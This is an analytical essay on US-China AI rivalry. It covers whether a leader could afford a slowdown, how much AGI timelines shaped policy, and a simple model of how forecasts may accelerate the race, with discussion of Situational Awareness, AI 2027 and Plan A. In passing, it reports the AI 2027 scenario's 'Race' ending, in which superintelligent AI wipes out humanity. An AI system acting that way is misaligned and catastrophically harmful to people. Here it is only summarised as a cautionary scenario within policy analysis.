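*Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence with AGI. This question is useful even when nobody knows when AGI will arrive. A few months' lead might be decisive if power came mainly from having the best model, but if it came mainly from using AI in factories, offices and armies, the country that built AGI first could still lose to one that adopted it faster. China's emphasis on adoption would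 then be a serious bid for power, even without a race to AGI.

### Whether the leader can afford to slow down

American opponents of a slowdown argue that any pause would give China the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge if it had a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" for his own proposal.

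Trump's version of the argument would rule out slowing down at any time, because a country with a small lead can't risk losing it and one with a large lead should keep it large. Anthropic instead argues that a large lead lets a country be more cautious, while a close race pushes companies to release models sooner and makes governments reluctant to regulate them. On that view, a lead is valuable partly because a country can give up some of it to proceed more carefully.

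How long the lead would last depends on how fast China moves. Suppose that the United States halves its pace, and measure its lead in months of progress at the old American pace:

| American lead | China advances at the old American pace | China advances at three-quarters of that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Catches up in 1 year | Catches up in 2 years |
| 12 months | Catches up in 2 years | Catches up in 4 years |
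| 24 months | Catches up in 4 years | Catches up in 8 years |

If China also advanced at half the old pace, it would not catch up at all. This could happen without an agreement if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, because slower American progress would leave them less to copy. A shortage of chips would slow them too. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

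These considerations suggest that the United States could slow down for months without losing its lead, and perhaps for a few years if that lead is near the top of the range. They give less support to a unilateral pause of the many years that Lifland thinks safety could require. The calculation also depends on American companies keeping their models and methods secret. If China stole them, a 12-month lead could disappear immediately.

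Tighter chip controls make it easier for the United States to slow down, because they hold China back and give American companies time for safety work. They may also make an agreement harder to reach, because they support the Chinese claim that a slowdown is really containment. Washington tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump and Xi still discussed AI there. Chip controls and talks can therefore coexist for now, though neither country has yet had to accept a limit that would require a large sacrifice.

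### How much timelines explain

Most of the competition between the United States and China stems from a rivalry older than the belief that AGI is near. The United States restricted chip exports to China before short timelines became common. China began pursuing technological self-sufficiency even earlier, and launched its Made in China 2025 industrial policy years before the chip controls. Both countries would probably be competing over chips, exports and military AI in 2026 even if everyone expected AGI in 2060.

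Where short and long timelines would justify different policies, the visible choices suggest that governments were not sure AGI would arrive within two years and settle the contest. Washington continued to license H200 sales, and Chinese buyers apparently ordered few of the chips. A government with that certainty would have found either choice hard to justify. This evidence covers only the policies that outsiders can see. Secret programmes could support a different conclusion, and officials within a government may disagree.

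Timelines seem to have had more influence on diplomacy. In 2026, the two governments created a dialogue on AI and agreed on an incident channel. A Party journal warned about human survival, and Britain proposed a compact because self-improvement might be near. Rivalry alone would not explain why these steps came so close together. But Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face incident came in the same months, and they gave governments reasons to talk about AI accidents even if AGI was far away.

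The belief that AGI is near has more clearly changed what governments discuss than what they give up. Governments can talk about a shared danger at little risk, however near they think AGI is. But to accept a limit on training or on automated AI research, a government would have to believe the danger is close enough to justify risking its position against an old rival. Neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted such a limit.

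## Whether forecasts of AGI speed up the race

A forecast of AGI may affect when AGI arrives, because some of its readers decide how much to spend on AI and how strictly to regulate it.

### How the loop would work

Critics of short timelines describe a self-reinforcing loop in which a prominent forecast persuades people that AGI is nearer. Investors then put more money into AI, and officials feel more urgency about beating a rival. The money and political support bring in more chips and researchers, which speeds up progress. People take this as a sign that the forecast was right and shorten their timelines again.

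A simple model, meant only as an illustration, gives a sense of how large the effect could be. Suppose that each year people take off the believed wait for AGI takes k years off the real one, and that they then shorten their timelines by however much the real date has moved. If a forecast first shortens the believed wait by 5 years and k is 0.4, the response brings AGI 2 years nearer. People notice and take another 2 years off their timelines, which brings AGI nearer by a further 0.8 years, and so on. The total shift in belief is:

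5 + 5k + 5k² + … = 5/(1−k)

With k at 0.4, beliefs shift by 8.3 years and AGI arrives 3.3 years sooner, even if the first shift was a mistake. Suppose AGI would have arrived in 20 years and everyone correctly expected this. After the mistaken forecast, people come to expect AGI in 11.7 years, and it arrives in 16.7. They are still wrong by 5 years, but progress is faster than they used to expect, so the forecast seems partly confirmed. Belief in the supposed missile gap similarly led countries to build missiles sooner.

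| k | Total shift in belief | Effect on the arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.6 years | 1.4 years later |
| 0.1 | 5.6 years | 0.6 years sooner |
| 0.4 | 8.3 years | 3.3 years sooner |
| 0.8 | 25 years | 20 years sooner |

As k approaches 1, the total grows without limit, and even a small mistake could set off a headlong race. In practice, the loop would end when AGI arrived or when something outside the model, such as a chip shortage, stopped it. If people respond to short timelines mainly with restraint, k is negative and the forecast is partly self-defeating.

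The value of k probably also changes as AGI gets closer. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so money that investors commit because they expect AGI in two years may come too late to matter. But developers could still save time by cutting safety tests.

### How the race story reached Washington

Beliefs about a rival can also drive this loop, not only beliefs about when AGI will arrive. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including weaker safety precautions and a greater risk of conflict. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its ambitions in AI.

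Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he accepts that AI might one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes the claim that China is racing to gain that advantage. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

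Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on another paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, follows the story over nearly a decade:

- In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.
- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
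- In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.
- In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI action plan, including in every policy proposal.

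The companies clearly wanted to influence policy, but how far they succeeded is harder to show. The best evidence is that some people moved between institutions. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked on Schmidt's commission, was among the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022. But officials had military reasons for those controls even apart from AGI. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the think tank work that Transformer describes as shaping Biden's policy.

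Several of these appeals did not depend on AGI being near. Zuckerberg, for example, was defending facial recognition, and a company can use the fear of China against any rule that would slow it down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country should give up rules on AI because outrunning its adversary matters more. Edelman, a speaker in a Brookings discussion, doubted that the race motivates most American policy, and thought people overrate it because it is a simple explanation for something economically complex.

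The story of an AGI race could become true if China believed it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race even if it is not racing now. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the opening line of the American action plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. But a year later Chinese buyers appeared uninterested in H200 chips, which suggests that their government had not started a crash programme in response.

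### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected superintelligence to follow and to give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He called for much tighter security and a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to keep America ahead. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he warned that laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

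In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI development. A summary on his blog, For Our Posterity, dates this to 2027 or 2028. He wanted the race to end in an agreement. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of superintelligence.

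Fortune (2025) reported that technology founders and investors urgently shared the essay, that policymakers and national security officials circulated it, and that Ivanka Trump praised it online. An AI governance expert told the magazine that Aschenbrenner had presented well what was already common wisdom inside the laboratories. If so, the essay mainly spread existing beliefs to people with money and power, which is the first step in the loop.

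The essay's effect on investment is the easiest to trace. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund based on its argument, with early money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and other technology investors. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025 and AI shares fell, another large fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Aschenbrenner's fund grew to $45 billion. It then lost 67% in July 2026, when traders began to doubt the returns on AI infrastructure and the fund had to sell shares to repay its lenders.

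A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on AI risk, complained to Fortune that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy" and that the fund was "meaningfully providing capital". The second claim needs qualification, because a fund that buys listed shares usually pays another investor, not the company, though higher share prices make it cheaper for the company to raise money. The fund was also small compared with the large technology companies' own spending on data centres.

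There is less evidence that the essay changed policy. Five months after it came out, a commission advising Congress recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. But the commission might have done so without the essay, since its job was to warn about China and Altman had been making the Manhattan Project comparison since 2015. The essay cannot have caused the chip controls, which came 20 months earlier. As of early December 2026, the government had not taken over the leading laboratories.

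The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, worried that people who wanted to accelerate at all costs would use the essay whether or not its author agreed with them. Governments can accept its warning about China and ignore the proposed agreement.

### *AI 2027* and its most powerful reader

*AI 2027* came out ten months later, in April 2025, and was more of a warning than a call to race. In one of its scenario's two endings, "Race", developers keep going and superintelligent AI wipes out humanity. In the other, "Slowdown", they stop to make their systems safer. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) describes "Slowdown" as an ending in which AI turns out to be beneficial, while Rodriguez and Cox describe it as an irreversible concentration of power.

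Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. Vance confirmed in a 2025 interview that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause AI development in an emergency, he did not dismiss the idea but worried that China would carry on.

People who worry about AI risk disagreed about what this meant. Some thought readers had mistaken a story about unsafe AI for one about beating China. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would even consider a pause when Washington had treated China as its main technological rival for years. The administration's action plan that July still called for lighter regulation, so *AI 2027* evidently did not make the plan more cautious, though there is no sign that it made the plan more aggressive.

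### Whether talk of imminence serves the industry

Many critics think that forecasts of AGI mainly help the companies that make them. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into the computing infrastructure that large companies need. The institute says this promise also makes AI look inevitable, since if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, adds that defence contractors benefit from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory.

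*AGI Hype*, a forum post, compares how regulating present-day AI and regulating AGI would affect the industry. If AGI never arrives, rules aimed at present-day AI would limit what companies can do, while rules aimed at AGI would leave them largely free. If AGI does arrive, the effect of either set of rules on the industry is unclear. *AGI Hype* concludes that companies do best by directing attention to AGI, whether or not they expect it to arrive. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the related complaint that governments are preparing for hypothetical systems while their laws on surveillance and labour fall behind.

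The AI Now Institute also gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion in the 1980s, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed to meet its own goals. In terms of the loop, belief raised spending, but spending did little to speed up progress, so k was close to zero. The institute points out that the programme, like current AI development, relied on scaling up computing power and data. That parallel is weaker now, because scaling has since produced far more capable systems.

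Defenders of short timelines can reply that forecasts of fast progress have mostly been too cautious, as Todd found. Some sceptics were much further off. In mid-2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test", and saw no sign that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work. That November, Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero. AGI has not arrived, but the progress of 2026 makes such confidence hard to defend.

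This record is stronger evidence against the charge of exaggeration than against the charge of self-interest, because a company can profit from a true forecast. It also doesn't rule out the loop, which would help make forecasts come true. But Todd's predictions covered only 18 months, which is probably too short for investment attracted by the forecasts to have funded much of the progress that followed.

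A commenter on *AGI Hype* objected that executives' motives don't change whether AGI is near, and that policies chosen to resist hype could be disastrous if it is. The author accepted this, but wanted governments to rely on research from across the field rather than on the companies' own claims. METR's assessment of Anthropic partly met that demand, since METR is an outside group that checked the company's claims and found real acceleration.

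### Whether warnings of danger fed the race

Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, makes the harsher charge that people who wanted to slow AI down helped to speed it up. He argues that by announcing world-changing AI as imminent, they gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He suggests that this partly explains why Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones. But Hegseth could want fewer restrictions on a useful product even if he doesn't believe in AGI.

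The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a similar change in policy. In 2021 and 2022, experts were looking for ways to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in general. They then focused on China as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI and could gain a strategic advantage by reaching AGI first. The concern about misuse thus led to policies to help American companies build AGI sooner and to slow China down.

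The founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is stronger evidence that forecasts of AGI speed up the race. Their founders acted partly out of concern about how others would develop AI, as Tan's "saviour premium" would predict. But they already took AGI seriously, so their decisions are weak evidence of how public warnings affect everyone else.

Marcus's argument also depends on what would have happened if the worried people had kept quiet. ChatGPT attracted customers and investors because people found it useful, and companies would have promoted AGI anyway. The public might then have heard the same short timelines but less about the dangers. Warnings also helped produce the July 2026 letter and the later calls for a slower pace, which would have been harder to organise if few people had heard the case for caution.

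The *AI 2027* team later offered readers an alternative to racing. In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A", which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence under a "verified slowdown" and publish everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, calls a joint regulatory regime the linchpin of the plan.

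Plan A keeps the short timeline but proposes a different response to it. In the model, this would make k negative, but only if readers find a deal with China credible, which Vance evidently did not in 2025. Semafor reported that people who favour faster AI development had already criticised the plan. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen. By November, several members of his group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so there already seemed to be less time to negotiate a deal than the scenario assumed.

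### What happened when timelines lengthened

Around the end of 2025, the *AI 2027* team moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. In January 2026, the spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft came to about $645 billion, roughly 40% above their annualized spending in the third quarter of 2025. If public forecasts drive spending, the later forecast should have made companies at least a little more cautious.

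By October, the same forecasters had moved their dates earlier again, and the four companies' plans had risen to about $730 billion, 13% more than in January. The larger increase had come earlier, while the forecasters were moving their dates later. This is evidence against the idea that large companies follow the best-known public timelines, but it does not test whether they follow their own. Executives may never have shared the forecasters' doubts. Those doubts also lasted only a few months, and companies order buildings and chips long in advance.

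Washington did relax its policy during those months, allowing sales of H200 chips to China in December 2025. But even before the forecasters moved their dates, Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near. According to Transformer, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and said events had more or less disproved it. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke observe that the administration still described AI as a zero-sum race with China.

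Doubts about AGI seem to have changed how the government competed more than whether it did. Several of Biden's officials worried about AGI and tried to deny China the chips to build it. Under Trump, officials who were less worried defined winning as getting the world to use American technology, which made exports look like a victory. This is some evidence that timelines affect policy, although Nvidia's wish to sell chips would also have pushed policy toward exports.

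Revenue explains the spending at least as well as forecasts do. The frontier companies' revenue kept growing fast while the forecasts moved to later dates. The fall in chip shares in July 2026 also fits this explanation, because traders were worried about returns while the *AI 2027* team's timelines were stable or getting slightly shorter.

Chip supply limits how much a belief in AGI can speed up the race. When suppliers delivered computing capacity late in 2026, as they did to Microsoft, a stronger belief in AGI would not have made the capacity arrive sooner. When suppliers are already producing as much as they can, extra demand mostly raises prices, so k is smaller.

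The loop is especially hard to isolate because a better model both impresses forecasters and attracts paying customers. Timelines and spending can therefore change together even if neither affects the other. In April 2026, for example, a new Claude model's abilities helped persuade Kokotajlo to shorten his timeline and also made the model more useful to businesses.

Believing AGI is near probably still has some effect of its own. Zuckerberg said that the chance of superintelligence arriving early was a reason to build early, and Aschenbrenner's investors invested on the basis of a forecast. Even a modest effect could matter. Suppose that cutting the expected wait by a year raises spending enough to bring AGI two months nearer. Then k is one sixth, and a mistaken five-year cut grows to six years and brings AGI forward by one year. By the forecasts of late 2026, a year could be much of the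 time left for safety work.

A better test would compare companies that have similar customers and access to chips but whose leaders changed their AGI forecasts at different times. Outsiders rarely know what those leaders believed when they approved a budget. Internal records could show this, as the emails from Musk's lawsuit did for the founding of OpenAI.
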